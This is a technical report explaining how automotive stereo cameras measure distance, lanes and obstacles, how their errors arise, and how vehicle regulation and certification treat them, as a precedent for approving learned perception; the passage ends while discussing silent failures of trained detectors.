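# Automotive stereo cameras as a precedent for certifying learned perception in vehicles

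## What an automotive stereo camera does and what certification covers

An automotive stereo camera is a pair of cameras that face forward through a car's windscreen, a fixed distance apart (the baseline). Because the cameras sit side by side, a nearby object appears in a slightly different place in each image, and a computer uses the size of that shift (the disparity) to calculate the distance to the object. Production cars have used stereo cameras since 1999, at first to warn the driver and later to brake and steer. For much of that time, the software followed rules that engineers had written by hand. Newer perception software learns much of its behaviour from example images, and car makers and regulators have to decide what evidence would show that it is safe enough. The stereo camera may serve as a partial precedent because it is an earlier case of machine vision being allowed to control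 a car's brakes, and it has a long record.

### From two images to a braking command

As a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary car in its lane, its two cameras take pictures at the same instant. The software then has to find the patch of the left image that shows the same thing as a given patch of the right image, a step called stereo matching. *Image Recognition for On-Board Cameras and Distance Measurement Using Stereo Camera* (Shima, Matono and colleagues, 2012) describes how Subaru's system did this. The software divided a right-hand image of 512 by 128 pixels into a grid of 128 by 64 blocks and searched the left image for the best match to each block. It added up the pixel-by-pixel differences in brightness for each candidate and chose the one with the lowest total. The position of the match gives the disparity, which is the shift between the two images, and triangulation converts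 it into a distance. Nearer objects have a larger disparity.

The result is a distance for each block. To identify objects, further software groups neighbouring blocks that stand up from the road at about the same distance and decides whether the group looks like a vehicle, a pedestrian or something else. The same images show the painted lane markings, so the software can also work out where the car sits between them and whether the obstacle is in its path. The closing speed is the rate at which the distance shrinks from one pair of images to the next.

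The warning and braking decisions depend on the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which covers automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars and vans, requires a braking demand of at least 5 m/s². At that deceleration, a car needs a little over 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. For many car-to-car cases, the regulation also requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before braking starts, or about 30 metres from a stationary car in this example. Many cars brake harder than this and can wait longer. If the camera places the stationary car three metres too far away, braking starts three metres late and the moving car hits it at about 20 km/h.

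AEB is one of several functions a single stereo camera can support. Lane departure warning alerts a driver who is drifting out of the lane, and lane keeping steers the car back. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed but slows down to keep a gap to the car in front. According to Shima and colleagues, Subaru's 2010 system combined braking, cruise control and lane departure warning, and also alerted a driver who had failed to notice the car ahead pulling away from a traffic light. The version described in Fuji Heavy Industries' *FHI Reveals the Next Generation "EyeSight"* (2013) added steering assistance.

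### Four meanings of "certified"

Calling a stereo camera "certified" could mean any of four things, which differ in who does the judging and what they judge.

In **supplier qualification**, the camera maker privately shows the car maker that the part meets the car maker's specification, such as by surviving heat and vibration and keeping its optics within tolerance. According to carsales' *Subaru develops EyeSight crash avoidance system*, Hitachi developed the cameras and Subaru developed the software, so evidence about the hardware had to pass from Hitachi to Subaru. *Development of an Advanced Stereo Camera System* (Katahira, Shibata and Monji, 2007) lists better environmental resistance among the improvements that made its camera fit for cruise control and pre-crash safety.

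**Conformity to an ISO standard** is a claim about how a company developed its product and what evidence it can present. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. The manufacturer or supplier makes the case for conformity, and an outside assessor often checks it. An assessor's certificate may matter a good deal to customers, but it does not give anyone permission to sell a car.

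Type approval and self-certification are the two legal routes to market. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, a government authority approves a type of vehicle or system before sale. For AEB under United Nations Regulation 152, the vehicle manufacturer applies, provides documents on the system's basic design, and submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, the body that runs the tests. The regulation states that weather, road condition and traffic can all reduce performance below the required level, and that the approval process cannot cover every situation. The 2020 version allows a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 50 km/h to hit it at up to 25 km/h, even on a dry road in good light.

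The United States has no type approval for vehicles. Manufacturers certify their own products against the federal safety standards and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. NHTSA can test a vehicle afterwards. It has held that the test procedures in the standards apply to its own compliance testing (NHTSA, 2020), so a manufacturer can in principle base its certification on other evidence.

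**Consumer ratings**, such as those of Euro NCAP, tell buyers how car models compare. Chiba Prefecture's road safety plan describes Japan's rating programme as providing neutral, comparative safety information for each model. Ratings have no legal force, and a car with a good rating would not necessarily pass an approval test. When a UN working party discussed cyclist tests for Regulation 152, the car industry's representative objected that the draft included speeds too low for existing cars to handle, even cars that already met the corresponding rating test. According to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, covering those speeds would have meant modifying the cars to give their sensors a wider field of view.

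Japan also has a scheme that falls somewhere between approval and rating. The transport ministry (MLIT) describes it in *新車・後付装置の性能認定制度について*, an outline of performance certification for new cars and retrofitted devices. When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 km/h, any collision must occur at no more than 20 km/h. MLIT's published AEB list gives the applicant, vehicle type and model name, but not the sensor.

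### Whether any authority certifies the camera itself

The vehicle rules of the European Union, Japan and the United States regulate the function that a stereo camera serves, or the vehicle that performs that function. Under these rules, no authority certifies the camera itself as an instrument for perceiving the road.

Under the European Union's (2024) framework regulation on vehicle approval, a component can have its own approval only where a specific act expressly provides for one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which makes AEB and emergency lane keeping compulsory in new cars, lists such provisions in a table. Tyres, safety glazing and devices for indirect vision, such as mirrors, can all get component approval. For AEB, lane departure warning and emergency lane keeping, the component column is empty, as is the column for "separate technical units", which are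 devices that an authority can approve separately for specified vehicle types.

The same table does allow intelligent speed assistance, which may work by reading road signs, to be approved as a separate technical unit, so a box containing a forward camera could in principle hold its own approval for that one function. A camera's electronics can also be approved for electromagnetic compatibility, meaning that they neither cause harmful radio interference nor malfunction because of it. *Type Approval for Electro Magnetic Compatibility*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, requires the part either to have this approval or to be covered by the vehicle's. A camera could therefore carry a genuine approval mark that is unrelated to how well it sees.

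Japan comes closer to approving devices. Under MLIT's *装置の型式指定申請* (application for type designation of a device), the maker or seller of a device can apply, and must present the device to the national testing agency. MLIT's amending ordinance, *装置型式指定規則及び道路運送車両法関係手数料規則の一部を改正する省令*, added AEB for passenger cars to the eligible devices and treats an approval under Regulation 152 as equivalent. But the "device" here is the whole emergency braking system. In 2023 the ministry did designate a camera-based product, an aftermarket single-lens unit that warns of collisions and lane departures. The title of MLIT's *自動車の前面ガラスへ貼付する装置の指定について* (2023) indicates that this designation concerned devices stuck to the windscreen.

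In the United States, the NHTSA handbook lists the equipment that must meet a federal standard in its own right. The list includes brake hoses, seat belts, lamps and motorcycle helmets, but not cameras. A camera with a safety-related defect can still lead to a recall, because the duty to recall also covers equipment outside the list.

Redesigning the camera may require the whole vehicle's approval to be reconsidered. Under Regulation 152, the type and design of the braking system are among the features that define a vehicle type, and the same approval number cannot cover the same model with a different type of AEB. But the regulation defines AEB by what it does (detect an imminent collision and brake) and leaves the choice of sensor and software to the manufacturer. The years of approvals for cars with stereo cameras therefore contain no official finding about stereo vision that could apply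 to a newer kind of perception. The useful lessons are mostly in the engineering evidence behind those approvals.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Safety engineers sort that evidence by the kind of failure it addresses. A fault is a defect in hardware or software that makes the system depart from its design. For example, if the left image sensor freezes and keeps sending an old picture while the right one keeps updating, the matching software compares two different moments and gets the distances wrong. A functional insufficiency is a limitation that makes the system unsafe in some situation although nothing is broken. The carsales report gives the example of a plain white wall in a car park. Every patch of the wall looks the same, so the software has little to match, and the cameras may struggle to judge the distance.

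ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, addresses faults, while ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses functional insufficiencies. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) calls the two standards complementary and gives an object detector that assigns something to the wrong class as an example of an insufficiency. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) describes ISO 26262 as limited because it cannot account for a component's inability to comprehend its surroundings. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.

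Regulators do not always distinguish failure from insufficiency in the way the ISO terms do. Regulation 152 requires a failure warning when the system detects a "non-electrical failure condition", and its examples are sensor misalignment and sensor blindness. But a camera blinded by low sun is in working order, so an engineer using the ISO terms would probably call this an insufficiency.

ISO 26262 also grades how much rigour each hazard calls for. The grade is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, and it runs from A (lowest) to D (highest). Engineers take a malfunction in a driving situation, such as hard braking for no reason on a busy motorway, and rate three things:

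- **Severity**, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4: how commonly the car is in that driving situation. This is easy to misread as how often the malfunction happens, which plays no part in the rating.
- **Controllability**, from C0 to C3: how hard it would be for the driver or other people to avoid the harm, with C3 the hardest.

If any rating is zero, the hazard gets no ASIL. Otherwise the standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The motorway case would get ASIL C if a team rated it S2, E4 and C3. The same team would probably give a lower grade to a failure to brake in an emergency, because the driver ought to be braking anyway and emergencies are much rarer than motorway driving. The grade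 belongs to the hazard and passes down to the parts as requirements, so an "ASIL B camera" is one whose developers worked to that level's requirements, and it could still fail to measure the distance to the white wall.

### Hand-written rules, training, and the question they raise

Learned perception is software that detects or classifies what a sensor records, using parameters trained on data. In conventional code, an engineer writes the behaviour directly. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the developer of a neural network instead designs an architecture, which then learns its connections, usually from large amounts of labelled data.

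Honda's night vision system, announced in 2004, took the opposite approach. Shima and colleagues report that it measured distance with two far-infrared cameras and decided whether an object was a pedestrian from its height and the size of its head and shoulders. If it missed somebody, an engineer could look up which limit had excluded them, which isn't possible with a trained detector. The two approaches are ends of a range. Somebody had to choose Honda's size limits, presumably using pictures of people, and that is already a modest way of fitting a system to data. Further along the range, a stereo system can match its images by fixed rules and pass the result to a trained classifier, or use a neural network for the matching as well. Subaru is also moving toward trained perception. The chip maker AMD describes a next-generation EyeSight that combines the stereo camera with AI inference.

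"Learned" does not mean that the car keeps learning as it drives. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of how regulated vehicle systems use AI, retraining produces a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before a controlled update.

Only some of the evidence in the stereo record depended on geometry. The distance measurement did, because an object 20 metres away produces the same disparity whether it is a lorry, a cow or a sofa. A test against a foam car is therefore also evidence about measuring the distance to a cow, provided the matching works, which depends on surface texture, light and weather, as the white wall shows. Geometry gave no such support for classifying a shape as a pedestrian, even in 2004, since a person behind an open umbrella may not have the expected head and shoulders. Braking tests on a track only record whether the car slowed down in time, so they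 work the same way for any kind of perception. But the reason for expecting a similar result with an untested obstacle was partly geometric, and that reason does not apply to a detector that has learned from examples what a car looks like.

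## How two cameras measure distance, lane width and obstacles

The software measures distance with two cameras by correcting both images for the optics, aligning them, matching points between them, computing the disparity of each match and converting it into a distance. Lane and obstacle detection then use those distances. Most of these steps are geometry, so an engineer can calculate the size of their errors in advance. Matching errors are harder to predict because they depend on what the scene looks like.

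### Correcting and aligning the images

The geometry assumes ideal cameras, in which every ray of light passes straight through a single point. Real lenses distort the image, so a straight kerb near its edge appears slightly curved. *Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation* (Pinggera, 2018), a doctoral thesis based partly on papers written with Daimler researchers, describes the usual correction. A point at radius r from the image centre moves along that radius by a fraction k₁r² + k₂r⁴ of r, and smaller terms allow for lens elements slightly off-centre. The manufacturer photographs a target of known dimensions, such as a checkerboard, and solves for the coefficients. The car's software can then reverse the distortion in every frame.

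The two cameras do not point in exactly the same direction, however carefully they are mounted. A step called rectification warps both images so that they look as if they came from two identical cameras with parallel axes, mounted at the same height. After rectification, anything on row 60 of the left image is also on row 60 of the right image, but further to the left, so the matching software only has to search along one row instead of the whole image.

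Production systems have used dedicated hardware to correct the camera images. *Stereo Vision System for Advanced Vehicle Safety System* (Usami, Ohue and colleagues, 2007) describes a system sold in Europe and Japan from autumn 2006, in which one chip only converted the raw images into undistorted, parallel ones and another handled the heavy image computation. Fuji Heavy Industries and Hitachi Automotive Systems report in *ステレオカメラによる運転支援システム*, a summary of their prize-winning driver assistance system, that the chip in Subaru's 2010 EyeSight also evened out the sensitivity of the two cameras before matching.

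The effect of a slight misalignment depends on its direction. When one camera tilts up or down relative to the other, the matching software searches the wrong row. Pinggera simulated this with real motorway images and found that the average disparity barely changed but the scatter grew, especially for the most precise matching methods once the offset passed 0.2 pixels. A sideways turn is more dangerous because of how it affects the distance calculated from disparity.

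### Matching points and computing disparity

Subaru's software picks the candidate patch with the smallest total difference in brightness. If one camera's picture is slightly brighter, even the right candidate shows a large difference. Shima and colleagues list several remedies, the simplest of which is to subtract each patch's average brightness before comparing.

Stereo matching can be local or global. Local matching, which Subaru used, compares only the pixels around each point. It is fast, but has little information to use where the surface is plain. Global matching finds the set of disparities that best fits the whole image, usually with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbours. It handles noise better and gives smooth distances even across an object without texture, but requires much more computation.

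That smoothness has a drawback for safety. On a blank lorry side, a global method may fill in the middle from the edges, and the result will probably be right because lorry sides are flat. But the distance it gives for the middle is then partly an assumption about lorries, even though the output looks just like a measurement. Pinggera notes that the same smoothing tends to erase thin structures and small objects. (Newer systems may use a trained network for the matching, which can fail in ways of its own.)

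Measuring disparity in whole pixels is too coarse for driving. With the cameras 120 mm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 2.4 pixels. Rounding that to 2 would place the car at 60 metres, and rounding it to 3 would place it at 40. Matching software therefore estimates fractions of a pixel, often by fitting a curve through the scores of the best candidate and its neighbours. These estimates tend to cluster around whole numbers, an effect known as pixel locking. Pinggera found that pixel locking made semi-global matching, a widely used global method, the least accurate of those tested, and that a simple correction removed much of the disadvantage.

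### From disparity to distance

Take a point at distance Z ahead of the left camera and X to its right. By similar triangles, it appears fX/Z pixels to the right of the centre of the left image, where f is the focal length. The right camera sits further to the right by the baseline B, so in its image the point appears at f(X − B)/Z. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z, and rearranging gives:

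Z = fB/d

For the units to work, f must be in pixels, calculated as the focal length of the lens divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. With f = 1,000 pixels, an object one metre wide covers 100 pixels at 10 metres and 20 pixels at 50 metres. The sideways position X cancels out, and the calculation does not use the object's size or type.

The error formula follows from this one. Differentiating Z with respect to d gives −fB/d², which equals −Z²/(fB). If the disparity has a standard deviation of σ_d, then the standard deviation of the distance is approximately:

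σ_Z ≈ Z²σ_d/(fB)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. The following example assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a disparity error of 0.25 pixels, which are round numbers not taken from a particular product. With a 350 mm baseline, the error at 50 metres is 50² × 0.25 / (1,000 × 0.35), or about 1.8 metres. With a 120 mm baseline, it is about 5.2 metres.

How much this matters depends on speed. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example has to start braking about 19 metres from the obstacle, and at 20 metres the errors are only 0.3 metres for the long baseline and 0.8 metres for the short one. At 100 km/h it needs about 77 metres, where the errors are roughly 4 and 12 metres. A short baseline is good enough for braking in town but much weaker on a motorway. Katsumi (2014), in *アイサイト／富士重工業*, a magazine history of EyeSight, reports that Subaru's engineers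 wanted to add automatic braking after 1999 and needed steady measurements of a car 70 to 80 metres ahead. The sensors of the time had pixels too coarse for that, and the 2003 system added a radar.

A disparity error also causes a larger distance error when the disparity is too small than when it is too large. With the 120 mm baseline, a disparity a quarter of a pixel too small puts a car 50 metres away at 55.8 metres, while one a quarter of a pixel too large puts it at 45.3. The larger error delays braking because the car seems farther away than it is. For the same reason, as Pinggera shows, random disparity errors make the average distance estimate slightly too long.

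A disparity error of a quarter of a pixel looks cautious compared with Pinggera's measurements, though those were made in favourable conditions. Pinggera measured the error on about 200 vehicles at distances of 50 to 160 metres, using a long-range radar as the reference. The typical spread was between 0.075 and 0.13 pixels, depending on the matching method. With the cameras' baseline of 380 mm and focal length of 1,240 pixels, that is a distance error of 0.4 to 0.7 metres at 50 metres. The weather was mostly sunny, and the targets were vehicles that a classifier had already found and followed for more than 15 frames. The measure of spread also deliberately gave little weight to outliers, which is sensible for comparing algorithms, but outliers matter most in a safety argument.

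Closing speed is harder to measure than distance because it depends on the difference between two distances measured a moment apart. In the same experiment, the best methods had a disparity error that varied by about a twentieth of a pixel from one frame to the next. At 50 metres, this changes the measured distance by about 27 centimetres. At an assumed 20 frames a second, that would make a constant gap appear to close or open at 19 km/h. The software therefore has to follow the object over many frames and smooth the result, which takes time that may not be available in an emergency.

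### Baselines and a hundredth of a degree

Smoothing does not correct for a sideways turn of one camera relative to the other, because the resulting shift in disparity is the same in every frame. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an undetected change of 0.01° (0.000175 radians) in the angle between the cameras shifts the disparity by about 0.17 pixels. *Towards a Practical Stereo Vision Sensor* (Bansal, Jain and colleagues, 2005) gives the resulting error in distance as Z² times the angle in radians, divided by the baseline, where Z is the distance. At 50 metres with a 350 mm baseline, the error is about 1.25 metres. Bending one end of a 350 mm beam by about 0.06 mm, less than the thickness of a sheet of office paper, would turn a camera by that much.

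Pinggera also tested sideways offsets and found that the average disparity error rose in proportion to the offset, while the scatter stayed virtually the same. A car with this problem would get distances that were steady and plausible but wrong. Carmakers therefore have to keep checking the alignment throughout the car's life. They also make the unit stiff. In *スバル アイサイト Ver.2 （日立オートモティブシステムズ製） ティアダウン ショートレポート*, a teardown of the 2010 EyeSight, Fomalhaut Techno Solutions presumes that the unit's rigid metal beam was there to stop the cameras from shifting.

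The baselines of production units vary by a factor of about three, and Subaru's is the longest. Fuji Heavy Industries and Hitachi give 350 mm for the 2010 unit, and Katsumi gives the same figure. The companies' specification also lists 350 mm as the overall width of the housing, which can't be right if the lens centres are that far apart, and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions measured 392 mm. The parts maker Hitachi Astemo lists a baseline of 160 mm for its 2018 model. Bosch's lens axes are 12 cm apart, according to Automotive World's *Germany: Bosch launches stereo video camera*. Gardner Business Media's *Bosch's Camera Enables Emergency Braking* repeats the figure and adds that the whole device fits into the housing of the rear-view mirror, which is presumably why Bosch accepted the lower accuracy of a shorter baseline.

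The table applies the assumptions of the worked example to all three. These are calculated values and not the manufacturers' own accuracy figures.

| Unit | Baseline | Disparity at 50 m | Random error at 50 m | Bias at 50 m from 0.01° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru EyeSight (2010) | 350 mm | 7.0 px | 1.8 m | 1.25 m |
| Hitachi Astemo (2018) | 160 mm | 3.2 px | 3.9 m | 2.7 m |
| Bosch | 120 mm | 2.4 px | 5.2 m | 3.6 m |

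A higher-resolution sensor can make up for some of the difference. Gardner Business Media reports that the Bosch camera has 1,280 pixels across a 50° field of view. Assuming an ideal lens, its focal length is about 1,370 pixels rather than 1,000, which reduces the random error at 50 metres from 5.2 to 3.8 metres. A later Daimler research set-up had a baseline of only 210 mm, but its focal length of 2,300 pixels gave it almost the same random error as the cameras in Pinggera's experiment, which had a 380 mm baseline.

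The bias from a turned camera does not improve in this way, because the focal length cancels out of the formula. Sharper sensors have let manufacturers shrink the unit without losing much precision, but the cameras in a short unit must still stay more precisely aligned than those in a long one.

Advertised ranges also need some care. Hitachi Astemo gives a "detection distance" of 120 metres. Under the assumptions used here, a car at that distance has a disparity of 1.3 pixels, and its measured distance has a random error of more than 22 metres. The 120 metres is most likely the farthest distance at which the software can recognise a vehicle in the picture, which one camera can do alone. Bosch's *Next generation Multi purpose camera* (2018) gives separate ranges for the company's newer stereo camera, more than 150 metres for detecting vehicles but only 75 metres for stereo measurement.

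### Lane lines and lane width

According to Katsumi, EyeSight finds lane markings by scanning horizontally for a dark-white-dark pattern and calculating where the white part is in three dimensions. It accepts the white part as a marking only if it lies on the road surface. This check can reject a pale guard rail or a white stripe along the side of a van, either of which may look like a lane marking in a flat image.

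This leaves scattered points along each line, with gaps between the dashes and some false detections. The software then fits a lane model to the points, a smooth curve that the road could plausibly follow. A common model gives the sideways position of a line at distance Z as a + bZ + cZ²/2, where a is the distance from the car's centre line to the marking, b is the angle between the car and the lane, and c is the curvature of the road. Because the two edges of a lane are normally parallel, the software can use the same b and c for both, so a clear line on one side makes up for a worn one on the other.

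Lane width comes from the same similar triangles as before. If the two lines are Δu pixels apart in the image at a place where the road is Z metres away, the width is:

W = ZΔu/f

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, lane lines that are 175 pixels apart in the image at a distance of 20 metres are 20 × 175 / 1,000 = 3.5 metres apart on the road. Any error in distance causes a proportional error in width. With the 350 mm baseline, the random error of 0.3 metres at 20 metres changes the width by about 5 cm, and with the 120 mm baseline the change is about 15 cm.

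One camera can do most of this. On a flat road, a camera at height h sees the surface at distance Z fh/Z rows below the horizon. With the camera 1.3 metres above the road (another assumption), 65 rows below the horizon means 20 metres, and the lane width again comes out at 3.5 metres. But this method depends on locating the horizon accurately. If the nose of the car rises or dips by half a degree and the software does not correct for it, the same lane appears to be about 3.1 or 4.0 metres wide. Good single-camera software does correct for it, for example by tracking the point where the lane lines converge, but hills are harder to correct for. Stereo measures the distance to the paint directly, so it does not need to locate the horizon or assume a flat road.

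A lane departure warning needs only the gap between the wheel and the nearest line, not the lane's width. That line is close to the car, where errors from a sloping road are small. Shima and colleagues mention that lane keeping with a single camera was already in production by 2012. Bosch's 2018 brochure lists lane keeping and lane departure warning among the functions of its single camera. Reading road signs and dimming the headlights also require only one camera. According to Automotive World, a stereo unit can do both too because it contains one.

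So the lane-keeping record of cars with stereo cameras mainly reflects how well they detect lane markings by contrast. It applies about as well to a single-camera system as to another stereo system, and it provides little evidence about triangulation.

### Finding obstacles without naming them

Obstacle detection depends more heavily on stereo. The software first has to find the road, since an obstacle is something that stands up from it. On a flat road, the disparity of the surface is Bv/h, where v is the number of rows below the horizon and h is the height of the camera, so it increases steadily from the horizon to the bottom of the image. The back of a van is at nearly the same distance from bumper to roof, so its disparity is nearly constant. In a graph with disparity on the horizontal axis and image row on the vertical axis, the road forms a sloping line and each upright object forms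 a vertical one.

Real roads bend up and down. If a 2% climb begins 20 metres ahead, the road 50 metres away is 60 cm higher than a flat model would predict, and the software could mistake bare tarmac for an obstacle. If the road drops, the software may miss a low obstacle because it lies below the modelled surface. Pinggera lists several replacements for the flat model, from chains of short planes to flexible curves called splines. Each fits more roads, but a surface flexible enough to follow every bump can also bend over a small object.

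Once the software has found the road, it can group the points that rise above it. Katsumi says EyeSight puts these points into boxes and uses the size and outline of each box to identify the object. The formula for lane width also gives the width of the box. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide covers 36 pixels at 50 metres. Fuji Heavy Industries and Hitachi stress that width is important in town, where the system has to judge whether the car will hit an obstacle or pass beside it.

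Daimler's researchers developed a more compact description, the "stixel". The name is short for "stick" and "pixel", and a stixel is a thin upright strip of the image, a few pixels wide, with a single label and depth model. Cordts, Rehfeld and colleagues (2017), in *The Stixel World*, explain how the software divides each column of the image into such strips from bottom to top. Every strip belongs to one of three structural classes:

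- **Support**, meaning ground at a constant height, where disparity changes with the row as it does on the road.
- **Vertical**, meaning an upright surface at a constant distance, where disparity stays the same.
- **Sky**, which is infinitely far away and has no disparity.

A column can be divided into strips in a huge number of ways, so the software looks for the division with the lowest total penalty. The penalty increases when a strip fits the measured disparities badly or when the layout is unlikely, such as an object hovering above the road. Each additional strip also adds a fixed amount, which makes the software less likely to split the scene into fragments. A method called dynamic programming finds the division with the lowest penalty without trying them all. Because each column is a separate problem, the computer can work on many at once. A car appears as a row of adjacent vertical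 strips at about the same distance, which later software joins together.

Cordts and colleagues state that geometry alone is enough to tell the three classes apart. A sofa on the motorway becomes a set of vertical strips just as a car does, even though the software has no category for sofas. As an optional extra input, a neural network can estimate how likely each pixel is to be road, pavement, building, tree or vehicle. The stixel software uses these estimates to subdivide the classes, for example support into road and pavement, and vertical into trees and vehicles. The estimates also influence where the cuts fall, so a stixel system with this input is no longer purely geometric.

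Stereo cameras can detect obstacles without identifying them. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 37 types of obstacle, including a wooden pallet and a football, placed on the road in 13 street settings with uneven surfaces and difficult light. For each small patch of the image, the method checks whether a roughly flat plane, like the road, or a roughly upright one fits better. It calculates, for each plane, how the patch should look from the other camera and compares this with the actual picture. It needs no overall model of the road or list of objects. It found obstacles as low as 5 cm at a distance of 20 metres, with few false detections.

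Low objects are difficult to find because the software has to detect that they are slightly nearer than the road they hide. The difference in disparity is the object's disparity multiplied by its height and divided by the camera's height. If the camera is 1.3 metres up, a 5 cm object at 20 metres differs from the road by about 0.9 pixels in the researchers' set-up, with its 210 mm baseline and 2,300-pixel focal length. With a 120 mm baseline and a 1,000-pixel focal length, the difference is 0.23 pixels, which is less than the random error assumed earlier. The researchers' result therefore shows what geometry can do with good cameras, and a compact production unit of the 2010s would probably have missed many of the same objects.

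Pinggera describes detectors trained on a fixed set of classes as impressive for vehicles and pedestrians, even at long range, but unsuitable for kinds of objects missing from their training data. One alternative is to train a system to flag anything that does not look like road, but one such system, which had no depth information, also flagged harmless patches of flat road.

Manufacturers have used this contrast in their marketing. Gerhard Steiger of Bosch told Automotive World that a single camera "requires extensive training before it can distinguish between different types of objects", whereas a stereo camera can detect all obstacles by their movement and distance. He said stereo data alone can trigger emergency braking. Hitachi Astemo advertises the detection of "unknown 3D objects". "All obstacles" is too strong, given the football-sized exceptions and the matching failures described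 below, but a stereo system can measure an object's position and size before classifying it.

Classification still helps determine how the car should respond, because a pedestrian at the kerb may step out and a post of the same size will not. Exhaust or water spray can also appear in the distance data as a group of points above the road, and braking hard for it would be a false activation. The braking software may therefore require more evidence before reacting to an unclassified object, or may not react to it at all.

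Hitachi Astemo's 2018 unit already used machine learning to recognize objects. For the next generation, the company planned a neural network to find free space, and gave a person lying in the road and fallen cargo as examples of obstacles. Bosch lists deep learning for both its single and its stereo camera, and says the stereo version has the advantage of measuring the distance and speed of "generic objects".

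### Where matching fails

All of these distances depend on matching the right points. The simplest failures occur on blank surfaces, such as the white car park wall mentioned earlier. Good software detects these surfaces and leaves a gap in the distance map. The system that Bansal and colleagues tested left a gap when the image had too little texture, when the match was weak, or when several candidates fitted equally well. The method of Pinggera and colleagues likewise returns no result for a patch without enough texture. A gap is less misleading than a wrong distance, but it is not safe in itself. If the blank surface is the side of a lorry across the road, the system has to find the lorry from its edges, wheels and markings.

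Repetitive patterns are worse because the software may find an excellent match that is wrong. For example, a railing 20 metres away might have bars 10 cm apart. With the 350 mm baseline and 1,000-pixel focal length, the true disparity is 17.5 pixels and the bars are 5 pixels apart in the image. If the software matches each bar with its neighbour, the railing appears to be at 15.6 or 28 metres, depending on which neighbour it picks. Both errors are much larger than the standard deviation of 0.3 metres that the error formula gives at this distance.

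Occlusion occurs at the edge of every nearby object, because each camera sees a strip of background that the object hides from the other. For a pedestrian 10 metres away in front of a wall at 50 metres, the strip is 28 pixels wide. The strip has no match in the other image, so software that always returns a match will return a wrong one. This usually blurs the pedestrian's outline, making them seem wider or narrower than they are.

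Reflections break the assumption that both cameras see the same physical point. Each camera sees a highlight on a curved bonnet at a different place on the metal. On a wet road, a tail lamp's reflection can match well between the two images, and triangulation then places the lamp below the ground. Glass causes similar errors, because a patch of the image may contain both the window and whatever is behind it.

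Glare and darkness remove the texture that matching needs. Low sun or oncoming headlights can turn part of the image solid white, often a different part in each camera, and at night the differences between patches may be mostly sensor noise. Pinggera adds heavy rain, snow, fog and wet or dirty lenses to these conditions. Katsumi describes how Subaru's engineers sought out such conditions by following rain clouds on the weather forecast, waiting for foggy mornings and driving into the evening sun. When recognition faltered, the brakes came on in jerks.

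Some of the remedies bring in other kinds of information. Usami and colleagues lit the road with a near-infrared floodlight at night and combined the cameras with a radar. Fuji Heavy Industries and Hitachi list a patent for rainy nights, when recognition gets worse, that finds the vehicle ahead by its tail lamps. That is recognition by appearance, brought in at the point where the geometry has too little to work with. (A longer catalogue of such hazards exists for building sets of test images.)

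σ_Z doesn't account for any of these failures. The formula describes small random errors around a correct match, and Pinggera explicitly excludes gross errors from bad matches and poor calibration when introducing it. Bansal and colleagues measured the distance to a model car using cameras that were misaligned and then realigned in software. The average distance was so noisy that they discarded every point more than 30 metres from the true position before averaging. The median was much more stable, since a minority of extreme values hardly affects it, but it also fails when most of the points on an object are wrong, as they could be on a railing.

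The formula therefore limits the error only when the match is correct and the cameras are aligned. Under those conditions, a manufacturer can verify the formula with a modest number of measurements. No formula gives how often the match is correct, so Subaru's engineers had to investigate that by driving around Japan.

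## How learned perception fails without a geometric cause

An engineer can calculate the typical error in a stereo distance measurement from the baseline, the focal length and the disparity error, but nobody has an equivalent formula for whether a trained detector will find a pedestrian. The detector can miss a pedestrian in full view even when every component works and the cameras are perfectly aligned. Such misses have several causes, some easier to foresee than others.

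### What a detector learns and what its score means

People prepare the training data by drawing a box around every car, pedestrian and other relevant object in thousands of photographs and labeling each box with its class. The network then proposes boxes, and a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the human ones. The training program adjusts the network's millions of parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of photographs. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The images contained 139,549 cars but only 16,784 people, and the training ran through the set 100 times.

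For each box, the trained detector outputs a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's software keeps only boxes that score above a threshold, such as 0.5. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also lets through more boxes with nobody in them, which can cause false activations. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 are correct. But if the detector produces no box for a person, that person has no score.

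Testers usually count a person as found if the detector's box and the human-drawn box share at least half of the area they cover together. Recall is the proportion of people found, and precision is the proportion of boxes that are correct. Average precision combines the two across all confidence thresholds into one number between 0 and 1.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) measured the recall of YOLOv8l, a popular detector, on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. With a threshold of 0.5, it found 64.3% of the 10,777 people and missed about 3,800. Many of those it missed were probably small or half hidden, and a car would not miss people directly in front of it this often. The researchers call such misses "silent failures" because the detector gives no warning.

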